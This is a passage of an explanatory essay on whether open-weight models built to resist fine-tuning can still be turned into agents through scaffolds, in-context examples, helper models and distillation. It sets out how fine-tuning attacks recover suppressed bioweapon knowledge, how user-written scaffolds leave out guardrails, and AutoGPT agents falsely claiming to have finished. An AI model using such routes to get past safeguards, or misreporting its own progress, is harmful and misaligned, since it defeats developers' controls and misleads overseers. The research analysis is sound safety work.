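# Building agents from frozen language models through scaffolding and in-context learning

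## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a program that reads a text and predicts what comes next. An AI agent is a language model joined to software that lets it act. The software carries out commands that the model writes, returns the results to the model, and repeats this until the task ends. Many developers publish their models for anyone to download, and some researchers are looking for ways to publish a model that nobody can usefully train further. If a developer released such a model as a tool, good at answering questions but not trained to act, could other people still turn it into an agent?

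The developer would need the answer before releasing the model. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, point out that nobody can recall a published model and that users can retrain it at little cost to remove its safeguards. A model that resisted retraining would keep its safeguards. Whether it would also prevent people from building agents with it depends on how much of an agent's capability comes from the model and how much from the software around it.

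### Weights, context and scaffold

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, billions of them in a large model. Its context is the text it reads before it writes the next token, which is a word or part of a word. The model computes p(next token | context; weights), a probability for every possible next token. The software picks a token, adds it to the context and runs the calculation again. Apart from chance in picking tokens, only a change to the weights or the context can alter what the model writes.

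Developers set a model's weights in stages. In pretraining, they adjust the weights until the model predicts a vast body of text well. Post-training is all later training, mainly instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good answers, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens outputs that earn a high score. Agentic reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning in which the model is trained on multi-step tasks and the score depends on whether it succeeds. Fine-tuning is further gradient-based training of an existing model, which makes many small corrections to the weights, each in the direction that reduces error. Users often do this after a model is released. In-context learning involves no training and leaves the weights unchanged. Examples or information in the context change what the model does, but only while they remain in the context.

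A programmer's invoicing script gives wrong totals, so she pastes the code into a chatbot and asks what is wrong. The model identifies the bug, which is that the script rounds each line before adding the lines up, and writes a corrected version. She saves it, runs her tests, sees one fail and pastes the error message back into the chat. The model has supplied the diagnosis and the new code, but she has carried out every step on the computer herself.

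The same model can also run in a loop with a shell, a program that runs typed commands. A short script writes a context containing the goal, which is to make the tests pass, and the rule that any line in a certain format will run as a command. The model writes a command that lists the files. The script runs it, adds the output to the context and calls the model again. The model's next commands open the invoicing file, edit it and run the tests. A test fails, so the script adds the error message to the context, and the model writes another edit. The loop stops when the model writes that it has finished.

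That script is called a scaffold, or harness. The model and scaffold together make up the agent, and the record of its thoughts, commands and results is called a trajectory. If the script also puts two earlier repairs at the top of the context and the model copies their format, that is in-context learning. The model's weights are the same whether the programmer or the script runs the commands.

### Frozen models and base models

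A frozen model is one used with its weights unchanged, whatever training it had before. A base model is one that has had pretraining but no post-training. Most frozen agents in the research literature run on models that a developer had already trained to follow instructions, so part of their behaviour was in the weights before the scaffold was written. Confusing frozen models with base models can therefore lead a reader to credit the scaffold with all of the behaviour when an agent books a flight or repairs a program.

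A model is frozen when its user leaves the weights unchanged, and training-resistant when its developer has built the published weights so that fine-tuning gains little or damages the model. In the method from *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* (2026), the developer trains only a secret subset of the weights but publishes all of them, so that users who fine-tune the whole set get much worse results. A user who cannot train a resistant model can change only the context and the scaffold, just like a user who chooses not to train an ordinary model, so experiments on ordinary frozen models are relevant to the question.

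| | Users can fine-tune it | Fine-tuning gains little or damages it |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Outside the question: users can add any agent training they can afford | Inside the question: users get a bare text predictor, plus whatever context and scaffold they write |
| Post-trained model | Outside the question, for the same reason | Inside the question: users also inherit the instruction-following, and perhaps the tool use, that the developer trained in |

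A developer who wants to publish a useful question-answering tool will probably instruction-tune the model first, so the most likely release falls in the bottom right-hand cell. Such a model is also easier to turn into an agent, because it will tend to comply when told to answer only in shell commands. How well a bare text predictor can perform as an agent is a separate empirical question.

### Tool AI and its critics

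The idea of keeping AI as a tool is older than large language models. Karnofsky (2012), then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, put it forward in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a criticism of an organisation that worked on the dangers of future AI. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, and which has no reason to trick the driver. In his description, both a tool and an agent first calculate which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a fixed body of data D. The tool then summarises the calculation for the user, while the agent executes A.

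Very little separates a tool from an agent on this account. Karnofsky thought that nearly all modern software keeps the calculation separate from what the program does with the result, so a programmer can choose either version of step two. He noted that some tools already had an "agent mode", as IBM's Watson did when it played the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. He found this reassuring because the programmer made the choice. Some worried that people would build agents anyway in a race for power, and he answered that the remedy was "security measures aiming to stop humans from launching unsafe agent-AIs". Published weights make that remedy harder to apply, because anyone who downloads the model can write step two themselves.

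The best-known reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, first published in 2016 by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. Gwern's first argument is economic, that a human who approves every step is a bottleneck. If the overseer of a trading algorithm accounts for half the time each decision takes, no improvement to the algorithm can more than double the overall speed. The second argument is that agents will be more intelligent, because a system that can choose which data to look at, how long to compute and which experiment to run will learn more than one that must take its data as given. Gwern adds a short proof that agents are never worse than tools, since an agent can always decline to act and so function as a tool. The proof assumes, as Gwern states, that the agent has had enough data to learn when acting does not help, and real systems may not meet this condition. Gwern also lists a dissent,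 Eric Drexler's 2019 *Reframing Superintelligence*, which holds that narrow tools will still win out economically.

Most of this is about why people will want agents. The essay is less clear about whether someone with a fixed tool can make a good agent from it, and it contains evidence for both answers. In a later aside, Gwern writes that the danger of planning inside a tool had seemed mostly theoretical until GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, turned out to imitate agents well after learning only to predict text. That suggests a predictor already contains something an agent builder can use. But Gwern also notes that AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, reached professional strength by predicting human moves and superhuman strength only by playing against itself. On this view, a system confined to a static dataset cannot learn what the dataset leaves out. If that holds for language models, a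 scaffold can turn a predictor into an agent, though perhaps a mediocre one.

### Scientist AI

The most developed current proposal for a powerful system without agency is Scientist AI. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* as a system that takes a question and a candidate answer and returns the probability that the answer is true. They say agency has three "pillars", each a matter of degree: intelligence, affordances (the range of actions open to a system) and goal-directedness (a preference for some outcomes over others). Scientist AI is meant to be highly intelligent, with very few affordances and no goals.

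Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that someone could undo this. A user could build a program that repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to achieve some goal, carries out the answers through external scaffolding and feeds the new observations back in. They say the same of ordinary language models. A model trained only on human text has no goals of its own, but if the context states a goal at every step, the output is a sample of what a person with that goal would presumably have written. In terms of the three pillars, the weights supply the intelligence, the context supplies the goal, and the scaffold supplies the affordances. The scaffold can also keep the goal in the context from one call to the next, which matters because Bengio and colleagues hold that goal-directedness requires a persistent state.

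LawZero, the nonprofit where Bengio is scientific director, has published an overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues that addresses this problem. *The Scientist AI* says that access to the system will have to be restricted and regulated. Users of a public version could ask only factual questions, and none about what an agent would do in their position. A second copy of the system would filter out queries likely to cause serious harm. These controls are on the interface, so they work while LawZero, or somebody it trusts, runs the model. A person with a copy of the weights could run it without them. Scientist AI is a proposal about how to train a model, but it also relies on these restrictions to keep other people from making the model into an agent.

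The latest version, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026), by a team that Bengio leads, draws the boundary more formally. It addresses "implicit agency", which is goal-seeking that arises in training without anyone having asked for it. The training it describes never rewards the predictor for the effects of its answers on the world. Under its main theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most C × R. R is the largest share of dangerous predictors at any one level of training error, measured over the random starting points for training, and C is the most by which training can multiply that share. The proof takes only a few lines if one assumes that such a C exists, so the theorem's value depends on the arguments that both numbers are small. Those arguments are based on the idea that serious harm would take many coordinated false reassurances,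 which predictors at random starting points hardly ever give and which nothing in the training rewards.

Any agency the system needs comes from an explicit scaffold, whose selection criteria people can audit. The scaffold includes a guardrail, a rule that withholds an answer if giving it would raise the estimated odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount, compared with staying silent. The paper states that its guarantees do not rule out using the predictor inside an agentic system, and it treats the safety of agentic scaffolds built on the predictor as out of scope. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the press statement that accompanied the paper, adds that the argument does not cover deliberate misuse, and describes agentic extensions as current research. The most relevant detail for open release is that the guardrail is part of the scaffold, so anyone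 who writes their own scaffold can leave it out.

In a 2026 interview with the podcaster Robert Wiblin, Bengio granted that people are demanding and building agents with goals, and he offered the predictor, for the short term, as a better monitor for them. He no longer presents it mainly as a substitute for agents. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an agentic scaffold that proposes to deploy a software patch, and a predictor that estimates the benefits and harms before the patch is deployed.

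### The argument for training-resistant release

As a barrier to agents, training-resistant release depends on an argument with two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model becomes an agent only through agentic training, meaning training that teaches it to pursue goals over many steps.
2. Agentic training works by updating weights.
3. So if a developer publishes a model that has had no agentic training, and blocks updates to its weights, nobody can make an agent of it.

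The second premise is true by definition here, since learning from context changes no weights and so does not count as training. The first premise is the one in dispute. As stated, it conflicts with Karnofsky's account, in which a programmer makes an agent by rewriting one step, and with the recipe that Bengio and colleagues give for converting their own system. The conclusion also assumes that the block holds against a determined user.

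A weaker premise survives both objections. It holds that a model becomes a reliable and capable agent only through agentic training. Being able to build an agent from a tool doesn't show that the agent will complete its tasks. But this premise supports only a weaker conclusion, that blocking updates would keep agents performing poorly but would not prevent people from building them. Testing the same model in better and worse scaffolds, and with and without further training, would measure how poorly they perform.

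An early report from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, contains some evidence on each side. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) built four agents from versions of GPT-4 and Claude without doing any fine-tuning of their own. They gave the agents twelve tasks, ranging from finding a password in a file system to carrying out a complete phishing attack, and the agents completed only the easiest. The team judged it highly unlikely that casual users of those models, without access to fine-tuning, could build anything close to an agent able to sustain and copy itself. That judgement applied only to those models, which are now long out of date.

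They also compared a pre-release GPT-4 with the release version, which OpenAI had fine-tuned further to be helpful and harmless. The release version completed a few more tasks, although that training did not target such tasks. If the effect is real, a developer who instruction-tunes a tool may unintentionally give it some agent training, and the release would then no longer meet the condition in step 3. The comparison is weak evidence because it covered few tasks and the pre-release model ran in a scaffold adjusted for a shorter context.

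Kinniment and colleagues warned that their results did not set an upper limit on what others might build from the same "base model", their term for the model an agent runs on, whether or not it has been post-trained. They named three routes to more dangerous agents: fine-tuning, better scaffolding and prompting, and custom tools that help a model use outside services. Training-resistant weights would block fine-tuning but not the other two.

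## Weights that resist fine-tuning, and what they leave open

Anyone who holds a model's weights can compute gradients from them, however the developer prepared them. But the developer can influence where those gradients lead, so that following them does little to help the user.

Most methods for making weights resist fine-tuning protect against one kind of adaptation, such as relearning the biology of dangerous pathogens, and deliberately allow other training. These methods would not keep a tool from being turned into an agent, because training a model to book flights or repair programs looks like ordinary customisation. A developer who wants to prevent this needs weights that resist training in general.

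### Private Mask Pre-Training

A method with this wider aim is Private Mask Pre-Training, which *Towards Building Non-Fine-Tunable Foundation Models* introduced in February 2026. It has four steps:

1. The developer starts from random weights and begins pretraining on a small amount of text. At each update, the software measures how strongly the prediction error responds to each weight, and marks the 70% of weights with the strongest response.
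2. The marked set soon settles. Once successive sets overlap by at least 99% for five updates in a row, the developer fixes the set. This is the mask.
3. The developer then pretrains the model in full, but each update changes only the weights in the mask. The other 30% keep the random values they started with, although they still take part in every calculation.
4. The developer publishes all the weights together and keeps the mask secret.

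The idea comes from research on "lottery tickets", smaller networks inside a large one that can learn roughly as well as the whole. The paper calls its masked part sparse, though it makes up 70% of the model. A random mask of the same size gave weaker protection, so the choice of weights matters.

During pretraining, the masked weights adapt to the fixed random values around them. A user without the mask updates everything, so the random values begin to move and the trained weights no longer fit them. The paper expresses this with a second-order expansion of the pretraining loss L, which is the model's error on the kind of text it first learned from. If θ stands for the weights, and a user takes one step of size η along the gradient g of a new task, then

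L(θ − ηg) ≈ L(θ) − η ∇L·g + ½ η² gᵀHg

Here ∇L is the slope of the loss and H is its curvature, the rate at which the slope changes. The slope is zero for the masked weights because pretraining has found their best values. For the untrained weights, the paper assumes that the loss curves upwards like the sides of a valley. Any step that moves those weights therefore makes the last term positive and does some damage to what the model had learned.

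This explains how unmasked training can go wrong but does not prove that it must. The middle term can lower the loss, and it shrinks in proportion to η while the last term shrinks with η², so for small enough steps the middle term outweighs the last. Nobody has optimised the untrained weights, so there is probably room to improve them. Training all the weights on more text of the original kind should therefore lower the loss at first. The paper also plots the loss along random directions and finds that it climbs steeply when all the weights move and stays flat when only the masked ones do. That fits the curvature assumption, but fine-tuning does not move weights in random directions.

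The experiments tested models with the GPT-2 and TinyLlama designs on GLUE, a set of short language-understanding tasks. The table gives scores in per cent for the TinyLlama design, which has 1.1 billion weights, before and after someone without the mask fine-tuned all the weights.

| GLUE task | Ordinary model | Masked model |
|---|---|---|
| QNLI (does this sentence answer the question?) | 50.6 → 79.4 | 50.7 → 63.8 |
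| SST-2 (is this film review positive?) | 50.7 → 83.1 | 50.8 → 76.0 |
| QQP (do these two questions mean the same?) | 36.8 → 86.5 | 38.7 → 78.2 |
| MNLI, matched (does one sentence follow from another?) | 36.8 → 71.2 | 32.8 → 59.5 |
| CoLA (is this sentence grammatical?) | 37.0 → 68.4 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| RTE (a smaller test like MNLI) | 52.7 → 54.2 | 53.8 → 46.6 |

On QNLI, one of its better results, the mask cuts the fine-tuning gain from about 29 points to 13. On SST-2, QQP and MNLI, more than three-quarters of the normal gain survives. Fine-tuning raised seven of the masked model's nine scores and lowered only CoLA and RTE. The paper defines a "non-fine-tunable" model as one whose gains from unauthorised fine-tuning are substantially reduced, which is a much weaker property than the name suggests. This partial effect was stable, and neither other common step sizes nor longer training restored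 the full gain.

The paper also reports that the mask preserves the released model's ability, but the experiments hardly test this. The training settings imply about 164 million tokens of pretraining, which is very little, and both versions scored near chance on several tasks before fine-tuning, so there was little ability to preserve. The experiments also include no training on tool use or multi-step work, so it is unknown whether a mask would hold back agentic reinforcement learning on a capable model.

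A developer can give the mask to trusted users, who then update only the masked weights. In the TinyLlama tests, these users did as well as or better than users without the mask. But if one of them leaked the mask, everyone would have the same advantage, and the developer could not change the mask on copies already downloaded. The paper argues that nobody could reliably recover the mask from gradients, but it considers only an adversary who does not know how large the mask is or how masking affects the gradients.

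### Training against a simulated attacker

An earlier approach starts from a finished model. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called TAR (Tampering Attack Resistance). The developer first suppresses an unwanted ability with an existing method, which need not be durable. Then, in each of several hundred rounds, the software simulates an attack by fine-tuning the model for 64 steps and measures how much of the ability has returned. It adjusts the pre-attack weights so that the same attack would recover less. A second objective keeps the model's internal activity on ordinary text close to what it was before.

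The defence worked better when the developers maximised the entropy of the attacker's predictions, meaning how evenly the model spreads its probability over possible tokens, than when they maximised the attacker's prediction error. Maximising the error made it jump in the first few steps of the simulated attack, but it then fell back and the attacker recovered, whereas maximising entropy made the attack fail throughout.

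On multiple-choice questions related to biological weapons, an undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 70.5%, where guessing would give 25%. Across 26 fine-tuning attacks, most of them 500 steps long, the TAR model averaged 35.2%, while models with earlier safeguards recovered to between 61% and 66%. TAR also reduced accuracy on unrelated exam questions from 67.3% to 54.7%. It was less successful at making refusals durable. After tampering, 63.9% of attempts to get harmful answers worked, compared with 72.5% for the ordinary model. Its protection also varied when attackers trained only a small add-on to the weights or used some unfamiliar step sizes.

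This kind of work is broadly called model immunization. The developer chooses a harmful ability and, usually by optimising against a simulated attacker, prepares the weights so that later training towards that ability fails. A real attacker may act differently from the simulated one. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation*, tested this in November, mostly on systems that generate or classify images. They tested four methods, changing the attacker's data, the training settings or the starting weights one at a time.

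Li and colleagues measure protection as the percentage by which immunization reduces the attacker's final performance on the harmful task. Zero means no protection, and a negative number means that the immunized model learned the task better than the original did. MIMA, a method designed to stop an image generator from imitating several artists, averaged 20.8 against the attack its designers had planned for. Changing only the training settings lowered that average to −5.3. Immunizing a model against several variations in advance did not restore the protection. The evidence on language models is thinner because Li and colleagues tested only one method on three small models. In one of those tests, protection fell from about 80 to about −4.

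*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2026), from the same month, reports better robustness for language models. It begins with a weakness in earlier theory. Some methods try to make the harmful loss curve sharply in some directions and hardly at all in others, which gives it a large condition number κ, the ratio of its greatest curvature to its least. By a standard result for simple loss functions, the squared distance to the best weights after t steps is at most (1 − 1/κ)ᵗ times its starting value. This upper bound falls slowly when κ is large, but training can converge much faster than the bound if the gradients are large.

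BECON therefore also flattens the harmful loss around the released weights, so that an attacker's fine-tuning starts with small gradients. In a test where a fifth of a customer's fine-tuning data was harmful, the share of harmful responses was 23.9% with no special defence. Raising the condition number alone reduced it to 20.1%, flattening the loss alone reduced it to 10.4%, and doing both reduced it to 3.7%.

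Published weights are harder to protect, because an attacker can train them on nothing but harmful data for as long as they like. The next table shows what percentage of Llama-2-7B's responses were harmful after increasing amounts of such training. RepNoise is an older method that makes the model's internal activity on harmful text look random.

| Passes through the harmful data | TAR | RepNoise | BECON |
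|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 42.6 | 13.0 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 54.5 | 15.7 | 27.5 |
| 50 | 55.1 | 43.4 | 50.2 |
| 100 | 54.9 | 55.8 | 52.5 |

BECON does far better than the other two after five passes, but after a hundred the three are nearly level. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that BECON "slows harmful fine-tuning rather than preventing it". TAR had held up well against its own designers' attacks but gave way within five passes here, which is also a reason to be cautious about early results.

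These methods are meant to leave a model open to harmless training. Their designers count this as a strength, but it is a more basic drawback for someone who wants to prevent agents. After ordinary fine-tuning, the BECON model classified the sentiment of film reviews almost as well as an unprotected one (93.5% against 93.9%) and sorted news stories better (88.5% against 84.1%). Training on agent tasks would presumably work too. A developer could try to immunize a model against agent training specifically, but would have to simulate that training first, and it can involve any tool, any task and several kinds of algorithm. If protection covers little beyond the simulated attack, as in the experiments of Li and colleagues, most kinds of agent training would remain possible.

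### What a scaffold still has to work with

These methods all affect what happens when someone changes the weights. None is meant to weaken the forward pass, the calculation that turns a context into probabilities for the next token. In Private Mask Pre-Training, the forward pass uses every weight, trained or not. TAR includes an objective for preserving ordinary behaviour, and BECON's tests cover general knowledge and reasoning. Designers have to preserve the model's abilities, because overwriting the weights with noise would make it fully resistant to fine-tuning but useless.

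A scaffold uses only the forward pass and needs no gradients, so it works as well with a resistant model as with an ordinary one of equal ability. The released model can do anything inside a loop that it can do with instructions, error messages or examples in its context. Tamirisa and colleagues considered only attackers who fine-tune and excluded attacks through the prompt from their threat model.

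Resistance to fine-tuning can still weaken an agent indirectly when it reduces the model's general ability. A scaffold around the TAR model would be calling a noticeably worse model. But the developer would weaken the agent only by also giving a worse model to people who just wanted answers to questions.

Fine-tuning is not the only way to change a published model. In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint document from the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) list steering, model editing, merging and distillation among the changes that safeguards in the weights must withstand. They say that current off-the-shelf safeguards typically fail against these changes. They also mention early work on encrypting a model's parameters so that it can be modified or run only after an authorised decryption step. Preventing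 the model from running without authorisation would also stop unauthorised scaffolds from using it. Nobody has demonstrated this at the scale of frontier models, and a model that needs permission to run is not an open release in the usual sense.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

If a developer removes the text that teaches an ability before pretraining, the model's weights never acquire it. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep Ignorance* with knowledge related to biological weapons. They scanned the pretraining text for a list of technical terms, such as the names of pathogens, and flagged any document with two or more. In one version they discarded all the flagged documents, about 8% of the total. In another they used a small classifier in the last stage of training to restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computation needed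 for training.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion weights on 550 billion tokens each, more than 3,000 times as many as the masked models had. The filtered models did about as well as an unfiltered one on general tests and much worse on the biology questions. They also stayed resistant through 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text, over ten times what earlier safeguards could withstand. This is probably because most safeguards suppress knowledge that is still in the weights, and a little training uncovers it, whereas an attacker has to teach a filtered model the material from the beginning. Tse and colleagues rank filtering among the most durable defences now available.

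The filtered models could still use the missing knowledge, however, when it was in the context. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers, choosing ones that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract and trivial with it. Given the abstract, the filtered models did well, much like the unfiltered model. Removing one subject from the training text had not affected their ability to read a passage and use the information in it. A search tool in a scaffold could supply such passages automatically.

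This tests whether a model can look up an answer stated on the page. It does not show that a model could carry out a long technical project using papers it had never learned to understand. O'Brien and colleagues also point out that if a search tool can find the information, a person could use the tool without the model, so the model may add little.

Circuit breaking, a further safeguard, is a form of post-training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject. Filtered models that also had circuit breaking failed the questions even when given the abstract. But circuit breaking alone quickly stopped working under fine-tuning on unrelated text, and no combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. Training-resistant weights might help if they could protect a safeguard of this kind from fine-tuning, but none of these experiments tested that.

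The biology experiment is only a loose guide to what would happen if developers filtered out the text from which a model might learn to act. Facts about a few hazardous subjects occur in a small share of documents, and a list of terms will find most of them. But examples of people pursuing goals, trying things and responding to the results are everywhere in human writing. A model that had never read a command log or a debugging discussion would also be a poor programming assistant. Tse and colleagues note that researchers have not yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

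### Training a different model

Resistant weights protect one model. A user can leave that model alone and train another one to work with it.

Cai, Guo and colleagues (2026) did this with MemoPilot in *From Player to Master*. A frozen model plays a series of games against the same opponent. After each game, a second model, the memory writer, reads the record and revises a note of at most 512 tokens, which the player reads before the next game. The update is mₜ = G(eₜ, mₜ₋₁), where eₜ is the record of game t, mₜ is the note after it and G is the memory writer. Only G is trained. The note has a fixed layout, with a diagnosis of the opponent's strategy, a list of current hypotheses and how well each has held up, and advice for the next game.

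Training used reinforcement learning and rewarded each note according to the result of the next game. The software ran several series in parallel against one opponent, compared results at the same point in each, and made the notes that led to above-average results for the group more likely. In poker, every series in a group used the same cards, so that notes did not get credit for lucky hands. Rewarding a note for all later games instead of only the next one worked much worse, apparently because too much chance came between the note and the later results.

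The games were rock-paper-scissors, scored as rounds won minus rounds lost in a six-round match, and a form of poker, scored in chips. With Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct as the frozen player, the trained memory writer raised the average score over five games from 0.43 without memory to 3.28 in rock-paper-scissors, and from −1.36 to 2.03 in poker. The same memory writer without reinforcement learning produced averages of 0.21 and −0.23, so most of the improvement came from training it.

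When the researchers gave the player a true description of its opponent's strategy, it scored 0.75 and −0.48, far below its results with MemoPilot's notes. With advice written by experienced human players, it scored 1.00 and 1.08, still well below those results. The player, a frozen model, evidently had trouble turning correct facts into good moves, and MemoPilot had learned to write instructions that the player could follow.

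The most important result for resistant weights is that the helper also worked with a much larger model. Cai and colleagues trained it beside the 14-billion-weight player, then attached it unchanged to Qwen3-235B-A22B, which has 235 billion weights. The larger model's scores rose from 0.44 to 3.27 and from −1.46 to 1.31. The helper also has 14 billion weights, so it is small only by comparison, but many people can train a model of that size.

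These opponents followed scripted strategies with exploitable habits, and the poker score fell to 1.21 when the opponent changed every two games. The gains were smaller on more practical work. With feedback from a stream of related tasks, the share of tasks solved in at least one of four attempts rose from 69.5% to 73.5% for database queries and from 50.0% to 56.3% for data-science code. Both players had also been post-trained, so the experiment does not show that a helper could do the same for a base model.

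Proxy-tuning, which Alisa Liu and colleagues introduced in 2024, intervenes at the level of single tokens. It uses two copies of a small model, one fine-tuned for the task and one not. Before each token, the software takes the scores that the large model gives to every possible next token and adds the difference between the two small models' scores:

adjusted score = large model + (tuned small model − untuned small model)

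The difference represents what fine-tuning taught the small model, and the large model supplies the rest with its weights unchanged. The models need a common vocabulary, and the user needs the large model's full list of scores, which is available to anyone running published weights. In principle, a user could train the small model on agent tasks and apply the difference to a large model that resists training. The result would depend on how well the small model had learned the task, and its mistakes could accumulate over a long run.

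The remaining route is distillation. The user runs the frozen model in a scaffold on many tasks, collects the trajectories and fine-tunes an ordinary open model to imitate them. The new model does not inherit the frozen model's resistance to fine-tuning, because that resistance depends on the particular values of the frozen model's weights, which the new model does not share. The new agent may lack some of the frozen model's ability, especially if it is smaller, but it can also be more reliable. If the frozen model completes a task once in twenty attempts, the user can discard the nineteen failures and train only on the success. This method provides no successful examples for tasks that the frozen model never completes.

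## How a prompt and a loop make a fixed model act

A scaffold that makes a frozen model act can be very short. This one, in pseudocode, is complete except for the details of its tools:

```
context = rules + list of tools + solved examples + goal
repeat up to 50 times:
    text = model(context)         # stop the model after one action
    action = parse(text)
    if action is finish[answer]:
        return answer
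    observation = run(action)     # or an error message, if it cannot run
    context = context + text + observation
return "no answer"
```

The loop works like the one in the invoicing example, except that the model also writes a thought before each action, such as a note on what to find out next. Researchers call each result that the program adds to the context an observation. The program stops when the model writes `finish`, or after 50 turns.

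Suppose the goal is to find the birth year of the architect of the Sydney Opera House, and the only tool is `search[name]`, which returns the opening sentences of a Wikipedia article. The run might take three turns:

1. The model writes that it first needs the architect's name, followed by `search[Sydney Opera House]`. The program fetches the opening of the article, which names Jørn Utzon, and adds it to the context.
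2. The model writes that it now needs Utzon's year of birth, followed by `search[Jørn Utzon]`. The program adds the opening of that article, which gives 1918.
3. The model writes that it has the answer, followed by `finish[1918]`. The program recognises the stop signal and returns 1918 to the user.

The program has to stop the model after each action. In a trajectory, an observation usually follows an action, so a model that kept writing would make up the Wikipedia article itself. The program inserts the real result instead, so the model continues from text actually retrieved from Wikipedia.

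Most of what makes this an agent is in the program. It keeps the goal in the context, its `repeat` line keeps the agent going, and its `run` function limits what the agent can do. If `run` can only search Wikipedia, the agent cannot send an email, however capable the model is. The model chooses the next step, which includes interpreting the last observation, detecting that something has gone wrong and deciding when the task is finished. A programmer can write the rest in an afternoon, but the agent relies on the model's weights to choose the next step because no programmer can write a general procedure for it.

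### ReAct

*ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) established this form of the loop. Earlier researchers had already fed results back to a language model directing a robot. ReAct, short for "reason and act", let the model write free-form thoughts between its actions. In the paper's notation, the context at step t is c_t = (o₁, a₁, ..., o_t), the observations and actions so far. The model supplies a policy π(a_t | c_t), which gives a probability for each possible next action. A thought counts as an extra kind of action that only adds text to the context, which gives the model more to work from at the next step.

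The model was Google's PaLM-540B, and the team left all 540 billion of its weights unchanged. PaLM had only been pretrained, so it was a base model as well as a frozen one, which is rare among later agents. It learned the format from a few trajectories that people had written and placed in its context.

Yao and colleagues tested it in two simulated environments. ALFWorld is a text game about household tasks, such as finding a sheet of paper and examining it under a desk lamp. A game can have more than 50 locations and take an expert more than 50 steps to finish. WebShop is an imitation online shop with 1.18 million real products, where the agent must buy an item that meets a written request. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed.

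| System | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Agent trained by imitating demonstrations | 37 | 29.1 |
| The same, with added reinforcement learning | not reported | 28.7 |
| Frozen PaLM, actions only | 45 | 30.1 |
| Frozen PaLM, thoughts and actions (ReAct) | 71 | 40.0 |
| Human experts | not reported | 59.6 |

The trained ALFWorld agent, BUTLER, learned from about 100,000 expert demonstrations for each type of task, while PaLM had two examples in its context. In WebShop, the imitation agent learned from 1,012 human trajectories, and PaLM had one example.

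These comparisons somewhat overstate the frozen model's advantage. The ALFWorld figures are the best of several trials. ReAct's average over six prompts was 57%, though even its worst prompt, at 48%, beat BUTLER. BUTLER was also a weak baseline. In a footnote, Yao and colleagues mention that a fine-tuned GPT-2, a far smaller model than PaLM, had done much better than BUTLER after training on 3,553 tasks. They left it out because it had been trained on all the task types together. On questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles, ReAct answered 27.4% correctly, against 67.5% for the best trained system. In 2022, then, a frozen model with a prompt and a loop could outperform some trained agents but not the best trained systems.

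Yao and colleagues examined a sample of the wrong answers to the Wikipedia questions. None came from invented facts, which caused 56% of the errors when the same model reasoned without searching. With search, 47% of the errors came from faulty reasoning, often with the model repeating the same thought and action. In 23%, a search had returned nothing useful and the model had trouble recovering.

They also collected 3,000 of the frozen model's successful trajectories on these questions and fine-tuned smaller versions of PaLM to imitate them. Without this training, ReAct was the worst of four prompting methods for the smaller models. With it, the version with 62 billion weights outperformed the 540-billion-weight version under any of the prompting methods. The smaller models were evidently capable of the task, but a few examples in the context were not enough to get them to do it.

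Researchers disagree about why the prompt worked. Yao and colleagues credit the thoughts, and removing them from the same example trajectories did cut the best ALFWorld result from 71% to 45%. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes the performance to how closely the examples resemble the task. Small changes to the examples, such as replacing words with synonyms, disrupted performance. Yao and colleagues used separate examples for each of the six ALFWorld task types, so their experiment could not show how well the model would do with less similar ones. If the later paper is right, the frozen model was mostly adapting a solved case, and anyone building an agent for a new kind of task would first have to solve a similar task by hand.

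### AutoGPT and the agents of 2023

In March 2023 the developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT, a free program that ran OpenAI's GPT-4 in a loop of this kind. A user entered a few goals, and the program let the model search the web, write files and set its own subtasks, with or without a person approving each step. It attracted a lot of attention, and other developers soon published similar programs.

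Users found that it often repeated searches, pursued unproductive subtasks or said it had finished when it had not. The agents that METR tested in the same year, described earlier, completed only the easiest of their twelve tasks. Unlike PaLM, GPT-4 had been through extensive post-training, but that training was mainly for answering people.

AutoGPT had a goal, a loop and more tools than ReAct, but its model did not choose well often enough. Small error rates compound over a long run. If an agent chooses correctly 95% of the time and never recovers from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. The loop has changed little since then. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026), an applied paper on 3D printing, describes the same cycle of thought, tool call and observation that Yao and colleagues used.

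### Context as a temporary change of weights

A few pages of text can make a fixed model behave as if it had been trained for a task. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) partly explains this with a piece of algebra.

Most language models are transformers, which are built from a stack of blocks. Each block has two main parts, an attention layer and a small network called an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention layer takes the current token, represented as a list of numbers, and mixes in information from the tokens before it. The MLP takes the result and first multiplies it by a matrix of weights, W. It handles each token separately, so the context can affect it only through the attention layer's output.

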